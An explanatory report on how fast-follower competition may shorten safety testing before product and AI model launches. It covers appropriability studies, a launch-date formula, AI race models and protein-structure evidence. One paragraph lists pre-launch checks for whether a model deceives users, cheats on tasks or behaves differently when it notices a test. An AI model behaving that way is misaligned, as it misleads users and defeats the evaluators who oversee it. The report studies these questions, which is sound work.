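# Fast-Follower Competition and Safety Testing Before Product and AI Model Launches

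## How fast copying could shorten safety tests

A fast follower is a firm that launches a product soon after another firm, the leader, has launched a similar one. Some followers copy the leader, while others were already working on the same idea and finished a little later. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* gives the example of Royal Crown, a small American drinks company that sold the first cola in a can and the first diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi-Cola followed almost immediately, and Royal Crown gained little from either idea. Artificial intelligence now has a similar pattern, with several developers selling models of roughly comparable ability.

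Many products also need safety tests before they go on sale. Drug companies run clinical trials, phone makers test batteries, and AI developers check new models for dangerous abilities. These tests take time, and a firm with a rival close behind may not want to spend it. Whether a given firm shortens its tests depends on how well it can protect an innovation from copying, how it picks a launch date, and who (if anyone) can stop the launch.

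### From a short lead to a short test

The basic argument is that a leader tests less when rivals can soon offer something comparable. The leader earns more while it is alone in the market, and fast copying shortens its lead time, the period between its own launch and the first comparable rival launch. Each week it spends testing a finished product takes another week off that period.

Safety tests shorten a developer's lead only if the rival's launch date doesn't depend on the developer's. Suppose a developer finishes a product on March 1, and a rival working independently will launch on June 1. Four weeks of tests cut the developer's time alone on the market from thirteen weeks to nine. But if the rival can begin only by buying the product and taking it apart, and then needs thirteen weeks, the tests delay both launches by four weeks. The developer keeps its thirteen-week lead, and its only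 loss is that its earnings start four weeks later. Copying that begins after launch therefore puts fairly little pressure on a leader to shorten its pre-launch tests. Parallel development puts on much more, as do leaks that let a rival start before the leader launches.

The leader is already selling while a follower tests. Each week the follower spends testing, the leader gains customers who may not switch later, and another follower may get the chance to launch first.

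Even when testing shortens a firm's lead over its competitors, the firm may not test less. It can hire more testers and run tests in parallel, or start testing during development. A regulator may require a minimum amount of testing. The firm also has to weigh the extra weeks of sales from launching earlier against the lawsuits, recalls and lost customers that a dangerous product can bring. Economists have put this trade-off into a formula for the best launch date.

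The pressure to shorten safety tests should be greatest where a lead is valuable but easily lost. Faster copying doesn't always increase that pressure. If rivals could match any product within days, and the resulting price war wiped out the profit, a head start would be worth almost nothing and nobody would skip a test to get one.

### Who is supposed to test less?

People who worry that competition erodes safety testing may mean that close rivalry makes every firm in a market test less, that followers test less than leaders, or that leaders test less because followers are close.

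These claims need different evidence. To check whether close rivalry lowers testing everywhere, researchers have to compare markets where rivals are closer or further apart, or compare the same market at different times as that distance changes. To check whether followers test less than leaders, they can compare firms within a market. That comparison may find no difference even when the whole market is cutting back, since leader and follower may both have halved their tests. The claim about leaders is the hardest to check because it requires a similar leader with nobody close behind. A leader that tests far more than its followers may still test much less than it would have without them.

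There is a further trap in comparing followers with leaders. A follower may run fewer tests because the leader's product has already shown which dangers are real and where to look for them. Fewer tests then need not mean less safety. (It can also go wrong: the follower may assume that its product shares the leader's good record when the two differ in some way that matters.)

### What counts as a cut corner

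A firm cuts corners on safety testing when, because of a rival, it gives tests less time or a narrower scope, chooses testers who are less independent, discloses less about the results, or acts on them less than it otherwise would have.

Time is the easiest of these to measure and probably the most misleading. A firm that goes from eight weeks of testing to three may have dropped half its tests, or it may have automated them. Scope covers which dangers the firm looks for, in which versions of the product and for which users. Independence depends on whether outsiders with real access do some of the testing, or only staff who report to the people who want to launch. Disclosure lets others see what the firm tested and what it found. The remaining one is whether the firm acts on its findings, since it can do well on the other four and still launch after finding a serious fault.

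Before launching an AI model, a developer typically measures dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or carrying out long tasks without supervision. It has people and other models try to get around the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. It tests whether the model deceives users, cheats on tasks, or acts differently when it seems to notice a test. It also checks for more ordinary faults like invented facts, bias and bad advice to people in distress. Some developers give outside organizations early access to run their own tests. The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before release, and describes them in a system card, a report published with the model. Some of these tests need the finished model, so they fall in the last weeks before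 launch, when a delay does the most damage.

### Who profits from an innovation

How long a lead lasts and how much it is worth depend on appropriability, the economists' term for how much of the profit from an innovation the innovator can keep from imitators. The standard treatment is Teece's 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation", and *Capturing Value* is a revised version of it.

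Teece asked why firms that invent something important often lose the market to someone else. Part of the answer is the regime of appropriability, meaning the nature of the technology and the strength of its legal protection. The regime is tight when the technology is fairly easy to protect, like the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and loose when protection is almost impossible. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, falls under a loose regime because anyone can apply it after reading about it. Written knowledge also spreads more easily than know-how that someone has to demonstrate. Teece considers tight regimes the exception because rivals can invent their way around many patents at modest cost.

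Who profits from an invention also depends on complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to make money from it, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. Some are generic, and an innovator can hire them from many suppliers. Others are specialized to the innovation and require large, irreversible investments. When the invention is easy to imitate, whoever controls the specialized assets is likely to collect most of the profit.

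Teece's main case is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British firm EMI developed it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than hospitals were used to, and it needed training, support and servicing that EMI could not provide. Rivals could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already had the sales forces and reputation, and General Electric was taking orders by 1976. EMI lost the lead in market share in 1978. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979. The collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover that same year.

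Teece writes about profit rather than safety, but the framework also applies to testing. Teece argues that an innovator with strong protection has time to run the trials it needs to get a design right before imitators overtake it. Those trials test what the market wants, but the same extra time would also allow safety tests. Complementary assets are partly a substitute for being early. A firm that owns the sales network (or, in AI, the computing power and the existing customers) can launch some weeks late and still win. If that is right, easy copying should put the most pressure on innovators that have little besides the invention.

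Launching early can also hurt a company. De Havilland's Comet was the first jet airliner in commercial service, but Teece describes its early design as flawed both technically and commercially. The worst flaw was metal fatigue, which broke up two Comets in flight in 1954. De Havilland had committed itself to the design by going into production. That commitment and the loss of reputation helped keep it from switching to the design that Boeing later made standard.

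### How fast and how cheaply rivals copy

"Imitation Costs and Patents", published in 1981 by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, was the first empirical study of imitation costs. According to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the researchers gathered data from firms in the American Northeast on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. The researchers measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's applied research to the day its product went on sale.

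On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. But for half of the products, the imitator took either less than 40 percent as long as the innovator or more time than the innovator had. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that wasn't in any patent.

The 70 percent figure covers everything from research to market launch, and an imitator saves time simply by knowing that the product works and which dead ends to avoid. The figure therefore doesn't show that followers skip tests.

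Patents gave limited protection against imitation. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent. The increase was about 30 percent for prescription drugs and about 7 percent for electronics and machinery. For chemicals, Mansfield gives about 10 percent, though a later survey team cites the 1981 study for a figure of 20 percentage points. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the application would have disclosed what the firm had kept secret.

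That later team, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), ran what economists call the Yale survey, reported in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. They asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business, covering nearly all of manufacturing, how well each method protects the advantage from a new product, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Sales and service efforts averaged 5.6, lead time 5.4, patents that prevent duplication 4.3, and secrecy 3.6. Among the eighteen best-covered industries, drugs were the only one in which a majority of respondents rated product patents above every other method. Levin and colleagues favor the explanation that a molecule is easy to identify, whereas it is hard to prove that a part of one complicated machine does the same job in the same way as a part of another.

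They also asked how long a capable rival would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. For a major unpatented product, the typical answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines of business and a year or less in 25. For a typical unpatented product, it was a year or less in 85 lines of business, including 18 where it was under six months. Most respondents thought only a handful of firms could duplicate an innovation, usually three to five for a major one.

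The executives rated independent research highest (5.0) as a way to learn about a rival's new product, ahead of taking the product apart (4.8), licensing (4.6) and hiring the rival's researchers (4.1). Rivals can do independent research in parallel with the leader, before its launch as well as after, so of these methods it is the most able to shorten the leader's lead by a week for each week of testing. The score doesn't measure how often this happens, because the executives were rating ways to learn about technology that a rival already had.

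In 1994 a team at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed a larger and more varied sample on the same topic. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) uses answers from 1,165 of the 1,478 industrial research labs that responded, leaving out the smallest firms. The survey asked labs for what percentage of their recent innovations each method had been effective, a more concrete measure than the earlier seven-point scale. For new products, secrecy ranked first in 17 industries, lead time in 13 and patents in none. The figures below are for new products.

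| Industry | Patents, score from 1 to 7 (Levin and colleagues) | Patents, % of innovations (Cohen and colleagues) | Secrecy, % (same survey) | Lead time, % (same survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6.5 | 50 | 54 | 50 |
| Computers | 3.4 | 41 | 44 | 61 |
| Communications equipment | 3.6 | 26 | 47 | 66 |
| All industries | 4.3 | 35 | 51 | 53 |

Much of the apparent conflict between the drug figures seems to come from which firms answered. The Yale team surveyed only publicly traded companies, which tend to be large. When Cohen and colleagues restricted their sample to firms with at least $500 million in sales, patents ranked first in drugs as well. Smaller firms were more likely to say that the cost of defending a patent in court deterred them from patenting.

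The rise of secrecy is harder to explain away. Across 33 comparable industries, secrecy never ranked first or second among ways to protect products in the earlier survey. In the later survey, it ranked that high in 24 of them. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know why.

How a firm protects its products affects which parts of safety testing it has a motive to weaken. A firm that relies on lead time has a motive to shorten tests or narrow their scope, while one that relies on secrecy may test just as long but has a motive to keep outside testers away from an unreleased product and to publish little about its findings. Neither survey asked about safety tests, so this is an inference from what the firms were trying to protect.

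Both surveys are also old, and they cover American manufacturing, not search engines or AI developers. Economists still seem to use the general result as a starting point. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) bases its model on evidence that patents don't effectively protect most innovations, so innovators have to recover their investment through lead time. In the model, lengthening the lead by slowing the spread of an idea makes society as a whole worse off. That loss is relevant to proposals for longer leads to make time for safety tests.

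### Does being first pay?

The argument that fast copying could shorten safety tests depends on the assumption that a lead over competitors is worth having. If it isn't, a firm that skips tests to launch first takes a risk without gaining anything.

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the theory in their 1988 article "First-Mover Advantages". A pioneer can gain from a technological head start, from taking scarce assets first, and from customers' difficulty in switching suppliers. But they also listed advantages of coming later. A follower can benefit from the pioneer's spending on research and on educating buyers, and it can wait until it is clear which technology will win.

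Some of the evidence favors pioneers. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, a study of 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods, found that pioneers had larger market shares when the second entrant took longer to arrive. Second entrants needed more than two decades to catch up. The finding about lead time is the most relevant of the group to the link between rivalry and testing because it concerns the length of the lead as well as the order of arrival.

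Studies of this kind often look only at brands that survived, so their market-share averages leave out pioneers that went bankrupt. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, estimated that only 53 percent of market pioneers survived. Their result depends a good deal on who counts as a pioneer. For instance, they treated Xerox as a follower in copiers, and critics objected that it was the pioneer. The more broadly a market is defined, the more likely a famous pioneer is to count as a follower of some forgotten earlier firm.

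*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study comparing 36 product categories, suggests that both sides may be right about different products. It found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants could build on newer technology. In the categories with data on what buyers value, pioneers did better where variety mattered more and worse where quality mattered more. Based on these findings, AI looks like a poor field for pioneers, since the technology improves fast and users care about quality. But AI models are very different from household goods, so estimating the value of a few months' lead in AI requires evidence about AI.

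A firm may also shorten its tests to gain a lead that turns out to be worthless. Managers decide when to launch based on what they believe about being first, and researchers have not settled how much of an advantage it is.

### Four industries side by side

Besides protection from copying, industries differ in whether they have a strong launch gate. A launch gate is a person, body or rule with the power to stop a launch until the product has passed its tests. Where the gate is strong, a firm can't drop the tests that the gate requires, whatever its rivals are doing. Some testing can safely wait until after release if the firm can undo the launch, but otherwise any fault the tests missed stays in circulation.

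| Product | Protection from copying | Launch gate | Can the firm undo a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Strong, mainly through patents | A state regulator, which must approve the drug | Partly: it can withdraw the drug but not the harm to people who took it |
| Smartphones | Moderate: lead time and sales networks count for more than patents | Radio rules, plus largely private safety certification | Software by an update, hardware only by a recall |
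| Search engines | Moderate: rivals can see features but not the code or the data behind them | The firm's own managers | Yes, usually fast |
| AI models | Weak to moderate: secrecy and computing power help, but rivals develop in parallel | Mostly the developer itself, with some legal duties | Yes for a model on its own servers, no for one whose trained parameters anyone can download |

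## Choosing a launch date when a rival may launch first

How long a firm should test a finished product depends on how much a lead is worth, how soon a rival is likely to launch, how fast tests find flaws, and how much of the damage from a flaw the firm would have to pay for.

### A formula for the best launch date

Suppose the firm tests for m weeks and then launches. The best m depends on five numbers:

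- V is what the firm earns by launching first, on top of what it would earn in second place.
- h is the rate at which a rival may launch. At h = 0.05, a rival that hasn't launched yet has about a 5 percent chance of doing so in the coming week.
- D is the damage to society if the firm launches with a serious flaw still in the product.
- s is the share of that damage that the firm itself bears, through lawsuits, recalls and lost customers.
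- k is the rate at which testing removes the risk. At k = 0.3, each week of tests has about a 26 percent chance of finding a flaw that earlier weeks missed.

After m weeks, exp(−hm) is the chance that the firm can still launch first, and exp(−km) is the chance that the flaw is still there. The firm's expected payoff is

constant + V·exp(−hm) − sD·exp(−km)

where the constant is what a safe product earns in second place. Another week of tests costs the firm about hV·exp(−hm), because the rival may launch in that week, and saves it about skD·exp(−km) in expected damage. As long as k exceeds h, the saving shrinks faster than the cost, so the firm should stop testing when the two are equal. That happens at

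m = ln[skD/(hV)] / (k − h)

The formula also requires skD to be larger than hV. Otherwise even the first week of tests costs more than it saves, and the firm does best to launch at once. If h exceeds k, the firm does best either to launch at once or to accept losing the lead and test without hurrying.

The best testing time is 9.9 weeks when a lead is worth $100 million, a flaw would do $1 billion of damage, the firm bears a fifth of that damage, h = 0.05 and k = 0.3. The table changes one input at a time.

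| Case | Best testing time | Chance of still being first | Chance that the flaw gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9.9 weeks | 61% | 5% |
| Lead worth twice as much (V = $200 million) | 7.2 weeks | 70% | 12% |
| Firm bears half as much of the damage (s = 0.1) | 7.2 weeks | 70% | 12% |
| Rival twice as fast (h = 0.10) | 9.0 weeks | 41% | 7% |
| Rival four times as fast (h = 0.20) | 11.0 weeks | 11% | 4% |

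Doubling the value of a lead shortens testing by almost three weeks and more than doubles the chance that the flaw gets through. Halving the firm's share of the damage has the same effect, because the formula depends only on the ratio of s to V. A firm that had to pay for all of the damage would test for 16.4 weeks. In this example, the firm's share of the damage matters more than the rival's speed.

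### Why a faster rival can mean longer tests

Doubling the rival's speed shortens the tests by about a week, but doubling it again makes them longer than they were at the start. An extra week of testing loses the firm its lead only if the rival launches during that week. A faster rival is more likely to launch in a given week if it hasn't already, but it is also more likely to have launched before then. With these numbers, the tests are shortest, at 8.9 weeks, when h is about 0.11. If the rival is faster than that, the firm is so likely to lose its lead anyway that rushing isn't worth the risk.

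This reversal depends on second place being worth the same however late the firm launches. If each week the firm launches after its rival instead costs it another $5 million, the best testing time falls from 8.3 weeks at h = 0.05 to 6.9 weeks at 0.10 and 6.2 weeks at 0.20, so a faster rival means shorter tests throughout that range. The constant value fits a product that sells about as well a month late, while the weekly loss fits one whose customers sign long contracts with whoever launches first.

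The formula also leaves out a firm's desire to start selling, which a real firm would have even with no rivals. In the model, the only reason not to wait is the risk of losing the lead, so the best testing time grows without limit as h approaches zero.

### What the firm knows about its rival

Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, similarly treated a rival's launch as a chance per unit of time that the firm can't influence. They studied how much to spend on research and assumed that latecomers earn nothing. Under that assumption, the threat of a rival can keep a firm from starting a project, but it won't make the firm abandon one it has already started. A comparison of test lengths would miss this deterrent effect because it covers only finished products.

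A constant h is convenient, but it implies, rather oddly, that a rival who has worked on a product for a year is no closer to launching than on the first day. In *Rivalry and the Timing of Innovation*, Fethke and Birch (1982) noted that economists usually made this assumption, and they built an alternative to avoid its limitations.

The assumption affects how long the firm tests. Suppose managers learn that the rival will launch in exactly three weeks. With the numbers above, launching just before then gives the firm the $100 million lead for $81 million in expected damage, so it cuts its tests to three weeks. If the rival is only two weeks away, beating it would bring $110 million in expected damage, more than the lead is worth, so the firm gives up the lead and tests for as long as it likes. A credible rumor about a rival's date can therefore shorten tests more than a general sense that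 rivals are close, but the effect can vanish if the rumored date is a week earlier.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI developers' existing safety frameworks govern whether to release an AI model but not when. However, their model of release timing doesn't include rival developers.

### When the rival has already launched

A follower whose rival is already on the market has no lead left to lose, but each week of tests still costs it customers. Call that loss c a week. The follower should test until another week of tests saves it exactly c, which gives

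m = ln(skD/c) / k

With the same flaw and tests, the best testing time is 8.3 weeks if the loss is $5 million a week and 11.3 weeks if it is $2 million a week. At $5 million a week, the best time falls to 6.0 weeks if the follower bears a tenth of the damage instead of a fifth.

The firm that still hoped to be first tested for 9.9 weeks. An otherwise identical follower tests for less time if waiting costs it more than about $3 million a week, and for longer if waiting costs it less. The theory doesn't determine whether followers' waiting costs are above or below that amount. A small newcomer may bear less of the damage than an established leader, since it has less reputation to lose and can go bankrupt before it pays its victims. But a follower with a strong sales network may lose very little by waiting.

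A follower that has learned from the leader's product where to look for flaws has a higher k. Doubling k to 0.6 in the $5 million case cuts the best testing time from 8.3 weeks to 5.3 and the chance that the flaw gets through from 8 percent to 4 percent.

So theory alone doesn't settle whether leaders or followers test less. It only shows which facts the answer depends on, and those will differ between industries. Real managers may also react to being behind in ways that no profit calculation captures. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this possibility with human players.

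### Leaders and followers in an AI race

In the launch-date formula, the rival's speed is a given number. In a real race, the rival also chooses how careful to be, and each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Several economists and AI researchers have modeled such races. Most of their models represent safety as a single level, a share of resources, or a pace of development rather than as weeks of testing before a launch, so their results apply only indirectly to testing.

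*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

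When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes less care if its followers are close. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level S, the second team has to go below S − Δ to overtake it, so winning is worth at most S − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth S(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back only if S is no greater than Δ/e, and the leader can't choose a higher safety level without risking being overtaken. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.15, it accepts an 85 percent chance.

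In the model, weaker teams do take less care if each team knows only its own capability, and a team's safety level is proportional to that capability. But the most capable team still wins, so the weak teams' carelessness causes a disaster only when every team is weak.

The risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with complete enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero when no capabilities are known, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when every team knows all of them. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 percent.

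The weakest part of the model is probably the score, which assumes that a team loses exactly one unit of capability for each unit of safety it adds. A test that finds a fault early can also save development time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a more careful version of the assumption, which is that companies have a reason to cut even safety work that speeds them up if other investments would speed them up more.

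The assumption of a single prize is another problem, because several AI developers sell comparable models at once, so coming second is worth something. Even where there is only one prize, followers may drop out, which would give the leader time to test. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a patent race in which an arbitrarily small head start makes followers give up, provided that both firms would lose money by staying in until the discovery.

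### More developers, more risk?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

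When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it is more or less dangerous on arrival depends on the same critical number. With few firms, extra resources may make the race safer because developers can do more safety work as well as move faster.

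*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

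In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. The risk rises partly because Gan divides the danger among the labs, so as more labs enter, each accounts for a smaller share and has less reason to slow down. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger, the labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

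### Why labs race in Gan's model

Three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. The labs don't do this on their own because each wants the prize and counts only a third of the danger its research creates for the industry.

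Gan removed these motives one at a time. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement from a common rule. If the labs first take full account of the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other, so a lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed.

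| Risk of catastrophe when labs race | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These percentages depend on assumed inputs, so they don't measure why AI companies race. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose, rather than observed, how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, using the value that makes racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. This attributes to the contest any of that spending the other motives don't explain. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value produces that level of spending. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures aren't specifically about a full-speed race.

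The bigger limitation for testing is that Gan fixes every lab's safety research at 5 percent of its computing power, so labs can go faster but can't cut the share they devote to safety. In a separate calculation, Gan required every lab to devote 25 percent to safety. The labs moved all of their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk fell only from 75 to 54 percent. A rule that requires more safety work may therefore lose part of its effect if developers can make up the time elsewhere.

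Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them equally. Both reasons for racing would then disappear, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. This agrees with the simple argument that nobody rushes for a lead that lasts only days. But AI labs work very differently, and a lab regains a head start whenever it delays publishing or keeps research to itself.

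### Can one developer slow down alone?

The models differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to going more slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment must be hard for the firm to drop. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards once a rival has released a comparably risky model, weakens the commitment.

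Gan is less hopeful. If one of three labs cuts its research share to near zero, as the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If one lab slows down only slightly, the other two also slow down a little if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less.

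*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why the same slowdown can work in one case and fail in another. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough they keep to the pace of safety research without any outside rule. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

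In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced. That loss is enough to make the leader race, but it would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up.

When the firms do manage to restrain themselves, only the leader holds back, while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. The follower's haste is harmless under the assumption that all the danger comes from the most advanced AI. That assumption is reasonable for a loss of control over a new kind of system, but not for faults specific to one product, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, because a follower can do that kind of harm with an AI well behind the leader's.

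### Hidden progress

AI developers often have unreleased models. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and assumed that a rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed. A firm can then race unseen during the delay and keep much of its lead, even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. Over part of the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies to track unreleased models could help.

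A long test period before a model's launch adds to the delay before outsiders learn about it, so more careful testing can make it harder for rivals to trust each other. Telling outsiders about the model at the start of testing would avoid this.

Faster news that a rival has stopped isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops can never start again. When news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster. But when each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, somewhat faster news can rule out the outcome in which both stop early, because each would rather wait for the other to stop first. Even faster news makes that outcome possible again.

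These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information makes a race more dangerous, mainly because the models differ in what firms can do with the information. In the older model, teams choose their safety level once, so a leader that learns of a close follower can only take more risk. In the newer models, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up or stop, and the prospect of that response can hold the rival back.

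## Experiments and field data on rivalry and careful work

Testing whether rivalry makes people less careful requires a measure of care that they can't manipulate. Firms rarely publish one, so some of the best field evidence comes from science. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the prestige, and teams tend not to disclose which protein they are working on.

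### Measuring care in protein structures

A team studying a protein's structure decides when its result is good enough, much as a firm decides when to stop testing a finished product. Most teams find the structure with X-rays. They grow crystals of the protein, which can take many attempts, and record how the crystals scatter X-rays. Then they build a model of the protein's atoms and adjust it until it fits the data. Extra time can improve both the crystals and the model.

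Journals require teams to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Hill and Stein combined three of its quality measures into one index:

- Resolution is the finest detail that the X-ray data can show.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits a portion of the data, about a tenth, that the team set aside while building it.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unlikely angle, which usually means the model is wrong.

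The archive calculates or checks all three, so a team can't exaggerate the quality of its own work. The measures also don't depend on how important the protein is.

Hill and Stein also needed to know how attractive each protein looked before anyone had solved it. They predicted how its paper would rank in citations over its first three years, using only facts that scientists could know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They used a statistical method called LASSO to select predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The prediction, which they call the protein's potential, explains only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation ranks.

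The launch-date formula takes a rival's speed as given. In their theory, each scientist decides how much to invest in starting a project, so projects with more potential are more likely to attract rivals. The theory therefore predicts that the more potential a project has, the more scientists will rush it.

### More potential, more haste

Hill and Stein tested this on about 16,000 structures that ordinary university and company labs were the first to solve. They counted a protein as being in a race if a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th (roughly 10 percent against 6 percent).

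Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap shrank but was still about half a standard deviation, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose fashionable proteins. The difference in time was no longer statistically significant. Their measure of time is also weaker than their measure of quality, because it starts when a team takes its crystals to the X-ray source and misses the months spent growing them.

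The loss of quality was large enough to matter for some uses, such as designing drugs around a protein, which requires a detailed structure. About 35 percent of the ordinary labs' structures fell short of a commonly proposed resolution cutoff.

### Rivalry or difficulty?

The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins are usually harder, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth.

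A better check compares other labs with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups publish journal papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other labs, so they have less reason to care about being first. If important proteins were just harder to solve, quality should fall about equally in both groups as a protein's potential rises.

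As proteins' potential rose, the quality of the structures fell much more steeply in ordinary labs than in structural-genomics groups. Based on the difference between the groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition makes labs finish high-potential structures over four months sooner than low-potential ones and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on their high-potential proteins. The two groups did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins and differed only as potential rose, as one would expect if rivalry were the cause.

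This estimate assumes that hidden difficulty rises with potential at the same rate in both groups. Quality also fell somewhat with potential in the structural-genomics groups, and the estimate subtracts that decline. The subtraction is correct if the decline comes from difficulty, but if those groups also race a little, the true effect of competition is larger than 0.4.

The structural-genomics groups also show why time spent is a poor measure of care. They finished more than a year sooner than the other labs on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper, yet their structures were at least as good.

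The most direct comparison is less favorable to the theory. Teams that were in a race finished about five months faster than other teams, but the quality of their structures was nearly the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that whether a race happened doesn't reliably show how much they feared one. They therefore looked at human proteins, which attract more rivals because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the extra competition was associated with quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports the theory only if the structures of human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason.

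### What scientists expect to do under pressure

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which 309 structural biologists answered. They randomly assigned the scientists to imagine either that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project or that this was very unlikely. Those who imagined a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others.

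The scientists surveyed then reported which of six checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing computer code, they would do before submitting a paper. The average score was 3.4 percent lower among those expecting a rival. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for repeating the main experiment and for running additional ones.

A wider version drew 8,237 complete responses from scientists in fields ranging from ecology to social psychology. Expected time fell in every field, and the score for checks fell in nearly all.

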